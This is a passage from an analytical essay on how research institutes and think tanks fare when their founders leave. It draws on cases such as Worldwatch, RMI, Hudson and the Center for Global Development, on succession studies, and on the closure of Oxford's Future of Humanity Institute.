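| Worldwatch Institute | Lester Brown became chairman in 2000 | Christopher Flavin, on staff since 1978 | Income fell from $2.8 million to $1.8 million between the 2012 and 2014 filings; closed in 2017 | Kept, with more emphasis on solutions |
| Earth Policy Institute | Brown retired in 2015 | Nobody | Income of $1.5 million in 2013; closed in 2015 | Survives in books and an archived website |
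| Rocky Mountain Institute | Amory Lovins became chairman and chief scientist in 2007 | Michael Potts, a trustee and former software executive | About 70 staff in 2013, more than 600 by 2024 | Still energy, with more emphasis on climate |
| Hudson Institute | Herman Kahn died suddenly in 1983 | Thomas Bell, from government and business | A $1.5 million grant over three years helped it move and continue | Kept the name and an interest in defence |
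| Center for Global Development | Nancy Birdsall stepped down after a planned search | Masood Ahmed, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Budget and staff grew by nearly half in seven years | Kept |

### Lester Brown's two institutes

Brown was among the best-known environmental writers of his time. State of the Planet's *As a Leading Environmental Organization Closes, Its Leader is Upbeat* credits him with 54 books, some co-written. In a memoir excerpt posted by the Earth Policy Institute (2014), he traces the Worldwatch Institute to a 1973 conversation in a swimming pool in Aspen, Colorado. He and Bill Dietel of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund found that they both wanted a research institute for global environmental problems. Brown sent Dietel a six-page proposal, and in 1974 the fund approved a $500,000 start-up grant. Brown brought his research assistant and his administrative assistant,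 and persuaded a journalism student to abandon a master's degree to run the information office.

At the start, Worldwatch therefore depended heavily on Brown for money and recruitment, but less for its reputation. His research assistant, Erik Eckholm, wrote its first paper, on the shortage of firewood in poor countries, and it led to a front-page story in The New York Times.

The handover at Worldwatch in 2000 was orderly. Brown, then 66, became chairman, and the board made Flavin acting president before confirming him in the post. BuildingGreen's *Flavin Replaces Brown as President of Worldwatch* (2000) reports that Flavin had contributed to all 17 editions of *State of the World*, the institute's annual report. In *What's Afoot at Worldwatch*, Ayres, the editor of the institute's magazine, introduced a "second generation" of authors and told readers that they were known for their knowledge,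 not "the marketability of their names". He also wrote that Worldwatch had spent its first 25 years drawing attention to environmental problems and would now concentrate on putting solutions into practice.

In May 2001, however, Brown announced a second institute, the Earth Policy Institute. He stayed on as Worldwatch's chairman and became a senior fellow there, according to GayToday's *Lester Brown Coins New Institute to Build Eco-Economy*. The new institute would issue short briefings for journalists and officials, which Brown said would supplement the longer studies by Worldwatch and others. But the two institutes worked on the same subject in the same city, and must often have approached the same editors and foundations. Janet Larsen, who became the new institute's director of research, had worked at Worldwatch, according to Penguin Random House's *Lester R Brown*. W. W. Norton remained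 Brown's American publisher.

It would help to know whether Worldwatch's donors followed Brown too, but the tax filings in InfluenceWatch's *Worldwatch Institute* begin in 2012. By then the institute was in poor financial health:

| Filing | Income | Spending | Assets | Liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2,798,787 | $2,106,885 | $529,203 | $580,208 |
| 2013 | $2,396,183 | $2,260,576 | $281,713 | $274,300 |
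| 2014 | $1,752,432 | $1,937,936 | $424,816 | $599,018 |
| 2015 | $3,128,323 | $1,636,324 | $2,165,235 | $847,438 |

Worldwatch owed more than it owned in two of these four filings, so it had almost no reserves to use if a grant ended. The jump in income in the last filing could have come from a single large gift or a multiyear grant, but spending fell, and the institute closed two years later.

The magazine had ended in 2010. Robert Engelman, another insider, succeeded Flavin in 2011. He stepped down as president in 2014 to return to research and writing, and the board's chairman, Ed Groark, became acting president (*Engelman to Step Down as Worldwatch Institute President* (2014)). Worldwatch seems never to have found a permanent replacement. According to SecureSustain's *Worldwatch Institute*, it closed in 2017 after a last *State of the World*, on education, and its website was unreachable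 from mid-2019.

Worldwatch kept its founder's mission to the end, still calling for renewable energy, an early end to population growth and a less consumerist culture. It also lasted 17 years after Brown gave up the presidency, longer than the Earth Policy Institute existed, so it is hard to blame his departure alone for the closure. He may have weakened Worldwatch by starting that second institute nearby, but Worldwatch was also selling reports and a magazine when readers could find more and more environmental data free online.

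### An institute that closed with its founder

Brown did not look for a successor at the Earth Policy Institute. In January 2015 its vice-president, Kauffman (2015), reported that Brown had decided to step down and end the institute's work that summer. Brown was 80, believed the institute had accomplished what it set out to do, and no longer wanted the responsibility of running an organization, although he planned to keep writing.

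The finances show how an independent institute can pay for its own closure. The 2013 figures come from Siviq and the 2015 figures from Intellispect's *Earth Policy Institute*. The 2014 figures are calculated from the year-on-year changes Siviq lists.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,474,723 | $1,143,355 | $1,932,208 |
| 2014 | $413,572 | $983,670 | $1,362,110 |
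| 2015 (closed in June) | $147,438 | $1,337,688 | $172,338 |

Income fell by 72 percent in 2014, before the public announcement. Brown may have stopped asking for money once he had decided to retire, or donors may have paid several years' grants in 2013. The institute still entered its last year with reserves worth more than a year's spending. In 2015 it spent most of them and paid its officers about $554,000, up from $287,000 in 2013. The increase probably includes severance pay.

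In Earth Policy Institute's *Au Revoir & Thank You!* (2015), the staff wrote that they were finding new jobs where they could continue their work. Rutgers, where Brown had studied, agreed to keep the institute's website available and to open a reading room named after him. Readers could still consult the work of the institute Brown closed on purpose, but the website of the one he handed over disappeared within a few years of its closure.

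By closing, the Earth Policy Institute avoided the long decline of the Neurosciences Institute, but it also ended work that might have continued. Larsen and two colleagues, Matt Roney and Emily Adams, had co-written Brown's last book there and could presumably have written another. It is less clear that foundations would have paid for a book without Brown's name on the cover, and nobody tested this.

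### Rocky Mountain Institute: the founder stays as chief scientist

Amory Lovins, a physicist who promotes energy efficiency, founded the Rocky Mountain Institute in Colorado with Hunter Lovins in 1982. In 2007 he was succeeded as chief executive by Michael Potts, who had been a trustee for two years and had previously run a software company. Lovins became chairman and chief scientist (Griffith, 2007, *RMI Announces New CEO*). The division of work was unusually clear, since Potts took over the management and the institute did not have to replace Lovins as its best-known thinker.

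Lovins was chief scientist until 2019 and later supported the institute as a trustee and contractor, according to the Vail Symposium. Nearly half of nonprofit founders who step down stay involved, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

The institute, now called RMI, had about 70 full-time staff when it named Jules Kortenhorst chief executive in 2013 (RMI). When he announced his departure nine years later, RMI (2022) reported more than 500 staff and record fundraising. By 2024 it had more than 600 staff and an annual budget above $120 million, according to the Holcim Foundation's *Amory Lovins*.

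The 2007 handover probably explains little of this growth. RMI was still fairly small six years after Lovins stopped running it, and it expanded when governments and philanthropists were paying more attention to climate change. But the handover did leave RMI able to grow when the money came. Kortenhorst's successor, Jon Creyts, had joined in 2012, so RMI was promoting someone who had worked on its programmes for a decade (RMI, 2022).

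RMI still studies its founder's subject, how people produce and use energy, but with more emphasis on climate. Outsiders have been slower to separate it from Lovins. The Holcim Foundation's profile of Lovins, last updated in August 2024, still lists him as chairman and chief scientist, though he had stepped down as chief scientist five years earlier.

Worldwatch and RMI were both American environmental institutes that changed leaders in the same decade, but Worldwatch closed and RMI grew enormously. One plausible reason is that Lovins kept his scientific work inside RMI, whereas Brown took his next books to a new institute. Another is that RMI calls itself a "think and do tank", and it may have been easier to raise money for practical projects than for reports. These two cases are not enough to show which explanation is right.

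### Hudson Institute: a sudden death and a new city

Herman Kahn became known for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a study of how a nuclear war might be fought and survived. The following year he founded the Hudson Institute at Croton-on-Hudson, New York, with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. According to Devex's *Hudson Institute*, Kahn set its mission of thinking about the future in unconventional ways. Its books included *The Year 2000*, in which he and Anthony Wiener extrapolated existing trends, and one that forecast Japan's economic success.

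Kahn died suddenly in July 1983, aged 61. The trustees concluded that the institute's future depended on moving to a community "more supportive of the organization and its mission", according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Hudson Institute*. Business and political leaders in Indianapolis wanted the institute to move there, and two Indiana universities supported the offer. The Lilly Endowment, a large local foundation, gave $1.5 million over three years (about $3.8 million in 2020 prices), and the state paid $100,000 towards the move. The president then was Thomas Bell, who had held senior posts in government and business.

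After Kahn's death, the Hudson Institute's trustees found supporters whose reasons for giving did not depend on him. A city that wants a national think tank can value one even without its famous founder. The Linus Pauling Institute also found a new home after its founder died, but it gave up its independence, while Hudson kept its own trustees. The accounts of Hudson's move do not give its income in Kahn's last year, so it is unclear how much of the lost income the new money replaced.

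The Indianapolis arrangement lasted about twenty years, until the Hudson Institute moved its headquarters to Washington in 2004. Researchers in Indianapolis were to finish their contracts, and the remaining staff planned to form a new think tank under Jay Hein, who had directed Hudson's work on civil society. The spin-off thus resulted from a move two decades after Kahn's death, when few of the staff involved can have owed their jobs to him.

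Hudson's message changed more than RMI's. After Kahn's death, the institute hired a more diverse research staff and broadened its subjects. Hudson Institute's *Message from the Chairman, President and CEO, and Chief Operating Officer* emphasized policy towards China and defence cooperation with American allies. It also cited speeches at Hudson by the vice-president and the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, who had received that year's Herman Kahn Award. Giving an award commits the institute to very little, but it fits Weber's account of rites that pass on a founder's charisma.

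Hudson still discusses Kahn's ideas. At an event for his centenary, recorded in Hudson Institute's *The Centenary of Herman Kahn*, a speaker applied his work on nuclear escalation to the war in Ukraine. Defence was Kahn's original subject, but he wrote about almost everything else as well, so it is hard to say which new topics would be a departure. Hudson has kept his name and part of his subject more clearly than its original mission, because advising governments on current policy is more conventional than the long-range forecasting he set it up to do.

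### Center for Global Development: a planned search

The Center for Global Development studies how rich countries' policies affect poor ones. Nancy Birdsall, its founding president and a former senior official of the Inter-American Development Bank, started it in 2001 with the economist Fred Bergsten and Edward Scott, a former American official.

In November 2015 Nancy Birdsall announced that she would step down as president of the Center for Global Development once a successor was in place, and would stay as a senior fellow. In the center's *Nancy Birdsall to Step Down as CGD President* (2015), she said the reasons for its success were "bigger than any one person". The board chose her successor. Birdsall (2015), in *A Letter from Nancy Birdsall*, explained that Lawrence Summers, the economist and board chair, would lead a search committee made up mainly of the board's executive committee.

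The search took about ten months. Summers (2016) named Masood Ahmed in *CGD's New President*. Ahmed had run the IMF's Middle East and Central Asia department and worked at the World Bank and Britain's development ministry. He arrived in early 2017, according to the Center for Global Development (2016), more than a year after Birdsall's announcement.

In 2016, Birdsall's last full year, the Center took in about $20.6 million and spent $13.7 million. The Center for Global Development (2023) reported that its budget and staffing had grown by nearly 50 percent under Ahmed. That figure comes from a press release praising him, and inflation explains part of the budget growth, though not the extra staff. The economist Rachel Glennerster then succeeded Ahmed, and Summers, still at the Center, welcomed her. This second orderly succession is better evidence than the first that the Center could outlast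 its founder, because Glennerster was not taking over from Birdsall.

The Center kept its name and its mission of combining academic research with practical proposals. Birdsall became president emerita and, according to VoxDev's *Nancy Birdsall*, a member of the board. The Center was an easier case than the others because, with three founders and a famous chairman, it probably never depended on Birdsall as heavily as Hudson did on Kahn. Its success is therefore limited evidence that a good search for a successor can rescue an institute that depends heavily on one founder.

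### What think-tank directors report

On Think Tanks, an organization that studies and advises policy research bodies, does not appear to have counted how often think tanks close after a founder leaves. Its working paper *Think tank leadership* draws on 45 interviews with current and former directors and 14 job advertisements. Directors have to set strategy, provide intellectual leadership, manage operations, and find money and partners. Few candidates will be equally good at all of this, which is an argument for dividing the work, as RMI did.

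According to On Think Tanks, smaller think tanks tend to promote one of their top researchers without recognizing that the person may prefer research to management. An insider who has never worked elsewhere may also find it harder to see what needs to change. Yet two of the three Latin American institutes in On Think Tanks' *Leadership transitions*, CIPPEC in Argentina and Fedesarrollo in Colombia, chose someone already on the staff. CIPPEC's founder, Nicolás Ducoté, was a former director, and Fedesarrollo customarily picks someone who works or has worked there. Worldwatch promoted insiders and closed, while RMI and the Center for Global Development first turned to people from outside the staff. But Montreal succeeded with directors who had trained there, so choosing an insider is not always a mistake.

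Founders can also do harm by staying too long. One founder-director in Belgrade told On Think Tanks, "I have stayed for too long. I have now run out of ideas." Interviews with directors probably understate this problem, since few people volunteer such an admission, and their staff might give a different account.

Directors also report that donors are moving from core funding to short-term project grants, according to On Think Tanks' *Six lessons from think tank directors on preparing for leadership roles*. This makes a change of leader harder to pay for. The Center for Global Development could take more than a year to find and install a president, and the Earth Policy Institute could spend its reserves on closing properly. An institute funded only by short-term project grants has little money for either.

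## What makes a handover from a founder work?

The histories suggest at least five explanations for why some institutes outlast their founders: core funding or an endowment, a host or backer that wants the institute, senior researchers with their own standing, a programme wider than the founder's theory, and a board able to appoint a successor. An institute needs more than the money to search carefully for a new director.

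The table applies these explanations to thirteen institutes as they were around the time of handover. The entries are judgements, and someone who knew one of the institutes well might change several.

| Institute | Core funding | Host or backer that wanted it | Senior researchers with own standing | Programme wider than founder's theory | Board or other body able to appoint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
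| Institut Pasteur | Unclear | None | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Independent |
| Montreal Neurological Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (university) | Continues in its university |
| Salk Institute | Partly | None | Yes | Yes | Partly | Independent |
| Linus Pauling Institute | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Absorbed |
| Bureau of Applied Social Research | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Closed and replaced |
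| Neurosciences Institute | No | None | Partly | No | Unclear | Closed |
| Starnberg institute | Yes | Divided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Hamburg Institute for Social Research | No | None | Yes | Yes | No | Closing in 2028 |
| Worldwatch Institute | No | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed after 17 years |
| Earth Policy Institute | Reserves only | None | Partly | Unclear | Not tested | Closed by choice |
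| Rocky Mountain Institute | Unclear | None | Partly | Yes | Yes | Independent and much larger |
| Hudson Institute | No | Yes (Indianapolis) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Independent |
| Center for Global Development | Probably | None | Probably | Yes | Yes | Independent |

No column separates the institutes that lasted from those that closed, so every explanation has exceptions.

**Core funding** as an explanation fits the Neurosciences Institute, which relied on gifts to Edelman and lost nearly all of them. It does not fit Starnberg, which had the Max Planck Society's money until the Society closed it. Some endowments also arrived too late to explain the handover. The Institut Pasteur says a bequest from the financier Daniel Osiris gave it the resources to plan for the future, including new land in Paris and a radium institute, but the money came more than a decade after Pasteur's death. Montreal's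 Killam endowment began five years into Rasmussen's term. Donors may prefer institutes that have already outlasted a founder, in which case an endowment is partly a result of a good handover.

**A willing host** could explain why the Linus Pauling Institute survived, since Oregon State University took it in, but not why the Salk Institute survived without a host. The explanation also risks being circular, because it is easy to say that Columbia didn't want the Bureau once Columbia had closed it. A fair test needs evidence from before the founder left. McGill was already paying Montreal's staff, and Oregon State had secured Pauling's papers eight years before he died, whereas Columbia had given the Bureau makeshift offices and almost no core funding. A careful observer might have guessed all three outcomes from this evidence, but the magazine data offer only weak evidence that affiliation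 softened the loss of a founding editor.

**Senior researchers with their own standing** help a handover most when they want to run the institute as it is. Their presence fits as an explanation at the Institut Pasteur, where Duclaux was already an eminent chemist, but not at Starnberg. Habermas was more famous than most founders, but he had his own research programme and inherited staff recruited for someone else's.

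**A wide programme** may also have helped the Institut Pasteur, whose five departments did not depend on one theory. The Linus Pauling Institute had a narrow programme but still found a new home by moderating it. Starnberg had the widest programme of all, but only Weizsäcker could direct it. The number of subjects therefore seems to matter less than whether someone other than the founder can direct them.

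**A board able to appoint a successor** may explain why the handover worked at the Center for Global Development, which found its new leader through a planned search. But Worldwatch's board also made an orderly appointment, in 2000, and the institute still closed. *Following a Nonprofit Founder* (Webb, 2016) explains why many founders leave weak boards behind. Founders tend to recruit people who will lend their good name and keep out of management, and donors who trusted the founder start asking who is governing only after the founder has gone. Webb works for an executive search firm, so he sees organizations at that point.

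A board also has to be able to choose a new leader more than once. More than a century after Pasteur's death, his institute's board ended a leadership crisis by voting with a two-thirds majority to appoint Alice Dautry director, according to The Scientist's *Troubled Pasteur gets new chief*.

The closest thing to a common factor among the institutes that lasted is that most had a funder or host, other than the founder, with its own reason to pay. Indianapolis wanted a national think tank, and the NIH was funding Salk's scientists for their own research. In Hamburg, by contrast, Reemtsma was still the main funder, and nobody else would take over on terms he accepted. The pattern is nearly true by definition, because an institute that nobody pays for will close. But trustees can check for it while the founder is still there by working out which funders would renew their grants if the founder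 left tomorrow.

### Famous survivors and tangled causes

People write histories of famous institutes, and institutes that survive have more time to become famous. This can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause of survival. Suppose 200 institutes lose their founders, 160 of them have a respected second scientist, and having one makes no difference to survival. If a quarter of the institutes survive, 40 of the 50 survivors will have had one. A historian who studied only the survivors would find a respected second scientist at four out of five and might well conclude that this had saved them.

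The table includes institutes that closed, which helps, but those were famous too. Oregon State is unlikely to have taken in an unknown chemist's institute, and Indianapolis might not have courted an unknown think tank. The table therefore probably makes survival look easier than it would be for the institute of a less celebrated founder.

The causes also tend to occur together. Strong scientists win grants, which cover costs and please the host, and a wide programme needs several strong scientists to run it. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and thirteen institutes can cover fewer than half of them. Montreal had all five advantages, so we can't tell from its history which one mattered. Starnberg is more useful because it had most of them and still closed.

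### What a first leader leaves behind

The table doesn't cover the habits an institute can inherit from its first leader. *Key attributes of successful research institutes* (Bradke, Maartens and Teichmann, 2023) describes how a "founding myth" and a research culture, often derived from the original leadership, become part of an institute's identity. It traces the informal manners of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge to Max Perutz, who also set an example of devotion to one problem by spending decades working out the structure of haemoglobin. It credits John Sulston with spreading a culture of open data and teamwork at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics centre near Cambridge.

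Bradke and colleagues wrote from experience, without measurements. Teichmann trained at the first of these laboratories and was working at the second, and people inside an institute may repeat its founding story because they like it. But a successor can also influence the culture. According to *The Pasteur Institute*, the almost monastic devotion of Roux, the second director after Pasteur, is still often considered a trait of the model Pasteur scientist.

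A founder's habits probably pass on more easily than a research agenda. A new researcher can learn over lunch that juniors may contradict the director, but can't as easily learn which problem the founder would have chosen next. An institute could therefore keep the founder's habits long after dropping the agenda.

### The Bridgespan study

The Bridgespan Group, a consultancy that advises nonprofits, studied how founders' handovers turn out (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway 2018, *Making Founder Successions Work*). It found 106 founder transitions between 2009 and 2015 in a random sample of 2,000 nonprofits from a database of American tax filings. It also surveyed board members and nonprofit leaders, whose answers covered another 202 transitions, and interviewed 49 people at 31 organizations.

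In the survey, 45 percent of founders stayed on in some role, 31 percent left amicably and completely, and 24 percent left involuntarily. Tuomala and colleagues concluded that the best arrangement was for the founder to stay in a new role while someone from inside the organization took over, after comparing such cases with every other founder transition.

| Result | Founder stayed and an insider took over | All other founder transitions |
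|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than in a control group | 47% | 39% |
| Successor lasted more than three years | 73% | 65% |
| Organization reported a successful transition | 88% | 69% |

Tuomala and colleagues report no significance tests. The figures on revenue and successors' tenure appear to come from the 106 transitions in the tax sample. Even if those were split evenly between the two groups, the standard error on each 8-point gap would be 9 or 10 points, so chance could easily account for both gaps. The 19-point gap in reported success is probably too large to be due to chance, but the organizations were assessing themselves.

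The comparison group is also a problem because it includes all the founders who were forced out, and Bridgespan found that those transitions were the least likely to succeed. As a hypothetical example, if a third of the comparison group were forced departures and 40 percent of these went well, the remaining transitions would have a success rate of between 83 and 84 percent, not far below 88.

Tuomala and colleagues recommend keeping the founder only if the founder wants the successor to succeed and the successor is willing to work with the founder. Boards that follow this rule will keep founders mainly where people already get on. The study found much the same pattern among long-serving chief executives who were not founders, with 87 percent of organizations reporting success when the chief executive stayed on, compared with 67 percent when they didn't. I therefore suspect that the figures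 reflect friendly handovers in general more than anything particular to founders.

The findings may not carry over to research institutes either. The tax sample covered organizations founded after 1975 with more than $3 million in revenue and excluded higher education, so it would have missed a small philosophy centre inside a university. It may also have the same survivor problem, because it may have missed nonprofits that collapsed after their founder left.

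### Insider or outsider?

Tuomala and colleagues say that internal successors are far less likely than external ones to fail in their first three years, though they publish no separate figure for this. They describe Citizen Schools, an education charity whose outside successor resigned after 19 months. The board then turned to Emily McCann, the charity's president, who had been the founder's choice but had doubted that she was ready. The case is a good argument for asking a reluctant insider a second time before hiring from outside.

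Promoting from within also has drawbacks. On Think Tanks warns that it can reproduce old biases, such as a preference for leaders from one social background. In its account of three Latin American handovers, it asks whether boards choose insiders because they fear the unknown or because they assume an internal handover will be smoother. CIPPEC in Argentina also chose an insider, but only after an open search. When its two founding directors left in 2010, it advertised openly and hired a headhunter, then chose Fernando Straface, who was running one of its programmes.

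A former insider can be a good compromise. When FUSADES, a think tank in El Salvador, had to replace a director of more than 22 years, it picked José Ángel Quiros, who had helped found it but was running a large government development project. Montreal did something similar with both Rasmussen and Feindel, who had trained there and made careers elsewhere before returning. Such people know the institute but don't owe their whole reputation to its founder. A founder might help by encouraging the best junior researchers to leave for a few years, although some will not come back.

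The choice of successor also depends on what the founder will do next. The Rocky Mountain Institute could hire a software executive because Lovins remained its chief scientist. If he had died, the institute would have needed a manager and an intellectual leader at once, and few people could have done both jobs.

### How long should the two overlap?

The documented overlaps vary from a month to several years:

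- At FUSADES, the outgoing director stayed for one month.
- At CIPPEC, the two founders met their successor weekly or monthly for five months, while he spent nearly six months getting to know donors and policymakers.
- At Right To Play, a children's charity in Toronto, the founder and his successor signed an agreement about who would do what over two years.
- In Montreal, Rasmussen worked alongside Penfield for five or six years before he became director.

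None of these sources examined whether the length of an overlap affected the result, but overlapping before the successor takes charge differs from overlapping afterwards. Rasmussen learned the job while Penfield was clearly still the director. Once the successor has the title, the founder's presence can confuse people. Right To Play's founder, Johann Koss, slipped back into his old role when staff brought him problems, and when the charity moved he briefly had the office next to his successor's. The board chair advised him to come in less, and his office became a lounge.

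Donors probably need a longer overlap between the two directors than staff do. Tuomala and colleagues recommend moving the staff's and board's loyalty to the successor straight away, and introducing the successor to funders more gradually. At the Drucker Institute, a management think tank in California, the departing director kept talking to donors but included his successor in the conversations. The institute paid for more than a year of this overlap from its reserves. An institute funded by project grants would struggle to pay two directors at once.

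### Should the founder leave, chair the board or return to research?

Several advisers disagree with Bridgespan and tell founders to go. Garry, in *When The Founder Won’t Let Go Of The Wheel*, advises them not to join the board or even become advisers. She admits that she ignored her own advice. After hiring a chief executive for the organization she had founded, she confirmed that her successor would lead an important meeting and then took it over. Lipton, in *The Founder’s Dilemma*, argues that without a clean break even the most talented successors struggle, because nobody is sure who decides. The Texas Commission on the Arts also discourages founders from staying, but wants those who do to agree with the new leader and the board on how they will be involved.

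These advisers rely on experience and give no counts. People whose founders behave well have less reason to call a consultant, so consultants probably see a disproportionate number of bad cases. Bridgespan's survey may have the opposite bias, if leaders of successful organizations were more willing to fill it in.

Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Table for Two* argues that founders and successors can work in the same organization under certain conditions, but that a board should not agree to this under pressure from the founder or because the organization depends too much on the founder. This advice is hard for a founder-centred institute to follow, because dependence is the main reason it would want the founder to stay. A board that keeps a founder for this reason needs to use the time to reduce the dependence, for instance by moving donor relationships to the successor.

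The evidence is least favourable to founders who stay on as board chair. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 successions at high-technology companies, controlling for earlier performance and for whether the old chief executive had been forced out. Successors whose predecessor stayed as chair moved less money between activities, sold fewer businesses and had fewer executives leave. Company performance also stayed closer to its previous level, with large gains prevented more than large losses. Successors made a burst of changes after the former chief executive gave up the chair, which suggests that they had been waiting to make them.

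Quigley and Hambrick studied companies, and most of the chief executives may not have been founders. But the mechanism seems likely to apply to an institute, where a successor might hesitate to close a programme while its creator chairs the meetings. Wendy Kopp, who founded Teach For America and later chaired its board, also saw a problem with founders staying on as chair. She told Bridgespan that whenever she asserted herself in that role, she risked looking like an overbearing founder.

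Consultancies' figures on company successions need some care. Spencer Stuart's *From Founder-Led to Founder-Inspired* (2024) reports that companies replaced 21 percent of founders' successors within two years, against 16 percent of all chief executives appointed in the same period. It also reports that 54 percent of 200 companies with an executive chair (a chair who also has management duties) did worse than their peers, but a figure so close to half could be chance. Hellauer, Kos and colleagues (2026), in *Leading After the Founder*, claim that founder handovers are two to three times as likely as others to fail or damage performance. Spencer Stuart's replacement rates give a ratio of about 1.3. The two firms may be measuring different things, but Hellauer and colleagues give no figures to check this.

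Bridgespan's survey offers some help in choosing a role. Respondents said whether the founder had made a positive difference at each task:

| Task | As a board member | As an adviser or consultant | As a staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money | 82% | 96% | 79% |
| Setting strategy | 74% | 67% | 36% |
| Mentoring the successor | 58% | 75% | 80% |
| Programme work | 47% | 69% | 67% |

If the published shares apply to all 202 transitions, only about 26 founders in the survey became board members and about 20 became staff, so small differences mean little. Still, the low score for staff members who set strategy is to be expected when a founder on the payroll keeps trying to run the organization.

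Scientists can go back to the work they did before they became directors, an option many charity founders lack. Birdsall did this as a senior fellow. Roberto Steiner, a former director of Fedesarrollo in Colombia, stayed as an associate researcher and liked being in "the office next door" when his successor needed him. Hellauer and colleagues think a specialist role suits founders with deep expertise, provided both sides agree who decides what, since the founder now reports to the successor. In an institute, the successor would also need to be able to turn down the founder's next project, which may be hard if it brings in the largest grant.

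Leaving completely is also risky, because a founder can take staff and donors along. CIPPEC's former directors did not hire its staff for at least a year after leaving. A similar promise from Brown would have protected Worldwatch from losing staff, but not donors, when he started his second institute.

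## Why did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute close with its founder still in charge?

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, while its founder, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, was still director and before a successor had been chosen. The institute had a rich donor and several senior researchers with reputations of their own, advantages that had helped other institutes outlast their founders.

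Most of what outsiders know about the closure comes from people who worked there. Anders Sandberg, who joined in 2006 and stayed to the end, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns in it that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from the institute's largest donor.

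Ough also sent the university detailed questions. It replied with the statement it had already issued, in which it said that it regularly reviews how it organizes research and had decided after such a review to close the institute. It added that researchers elsewhere in the university are likely to continue the work. The chair of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, declined an interview, so the Faculty's side of the story is largely missing.

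### From a three-year grant to forty staff

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty when he met James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wanted to pay for research on the future. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, repeats the institute's legend that the university seated the two men together at a dinner for donors, though Bostrom says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years.

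Bostrom had won Martin's support, but Martin gave his money to the university, which had its own reasons to please him. Martin spoke up for the institute whenever he visited Oxford. When he died in 2013, the institute lost a patron whom the university had to listen to.

The institute was poor at first, with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Until 2016, by Sandberg's figures, about 60 percent of its money came through Martin's school at Oxford. An insurance company and private donors supplied the rest in equal shares. Staff took on some projects mainly for the income, including work for the insurer on the danger of a whole industry relying on the same risk models.

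In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more capable than people. The foundation Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was roughly three times what Martin's school, the insurer and private donors had provided up to 2016, and the donation behind it was the largest the Faculty had ever received.

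Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff. Some worked in teams with wide autonomy, including the biosecurity and AI governance teams (AI governance is the study of how societies should control the development and use of AI). Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, ran a programme that gave young researchers two years to explore.

### The freeze

In 2020 the Faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, with occasional exceptions that the institute had to negotiate each time. According to Sandberg, the Faculty had already lacked the administrative capacity to hire as many people as the 2018 grant would pay for, and much of that money was never spent.

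The institute's employment practices made it especially vulnerable to a hiring freeze, because Oxford could shrink it without dismissing anyone. The institute hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to only about 30 percent of them, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss staff. If all 40 staff had been on such contracts, and the institute had renewed them at its usual rate while hiring nobody, only about 12 would have remained after one round. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal post, Sandberg says that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

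The AI governance team, by then the largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. By the time Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, left in June 2022, the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. The Faculty lent it a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

The Faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted him to return his computer.

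### Obstruction or neglect

Most of the staff blamed the Faculty. Sandberg's report describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former employee Ough spoke to believed the freeze was meant to throttle the institute. An administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford" for the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

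The delays also prevented some of the institute's research. Jan Kulveit had led a project forecasting the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropist offered to fund the work. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

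These accounts are better evidence that the Faculty was slow than that it was hostile. A department that mostly hires lecturers to replace retiring ones could easily have struggled with dozens of short-term posts in unfamiliar subjects. Bostrom says the university attributed the closure to a lack of operational bandwidth to manage the institute, which fits this reading. But somebody had to decide on a freeze and keep it in place for more than three years, and Oxford has not explained why.

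Other former staff thought Bostrom had caused much of the institute's trouble. In his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator, disinclined to communicate with staff. He wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university and that the institute had suffered for it. Singh, who was at times Bostrom's executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his office door only seven or eight times in five years.

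Cotton-Barratt had sent the letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies, but someone else passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but says it set the institute back administratively by about a year. It can't have caused the freeze, which had begun the year before, but the neglect it describes went back much further and could have contributed.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The Cambridge centre started in 2012, so some of the friction he remembered probably dates from years before the freeze. The offences were small, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email and travelling without risk assessments. The institute also forgot to cancel a SIM card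 it had bought for a visitor, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

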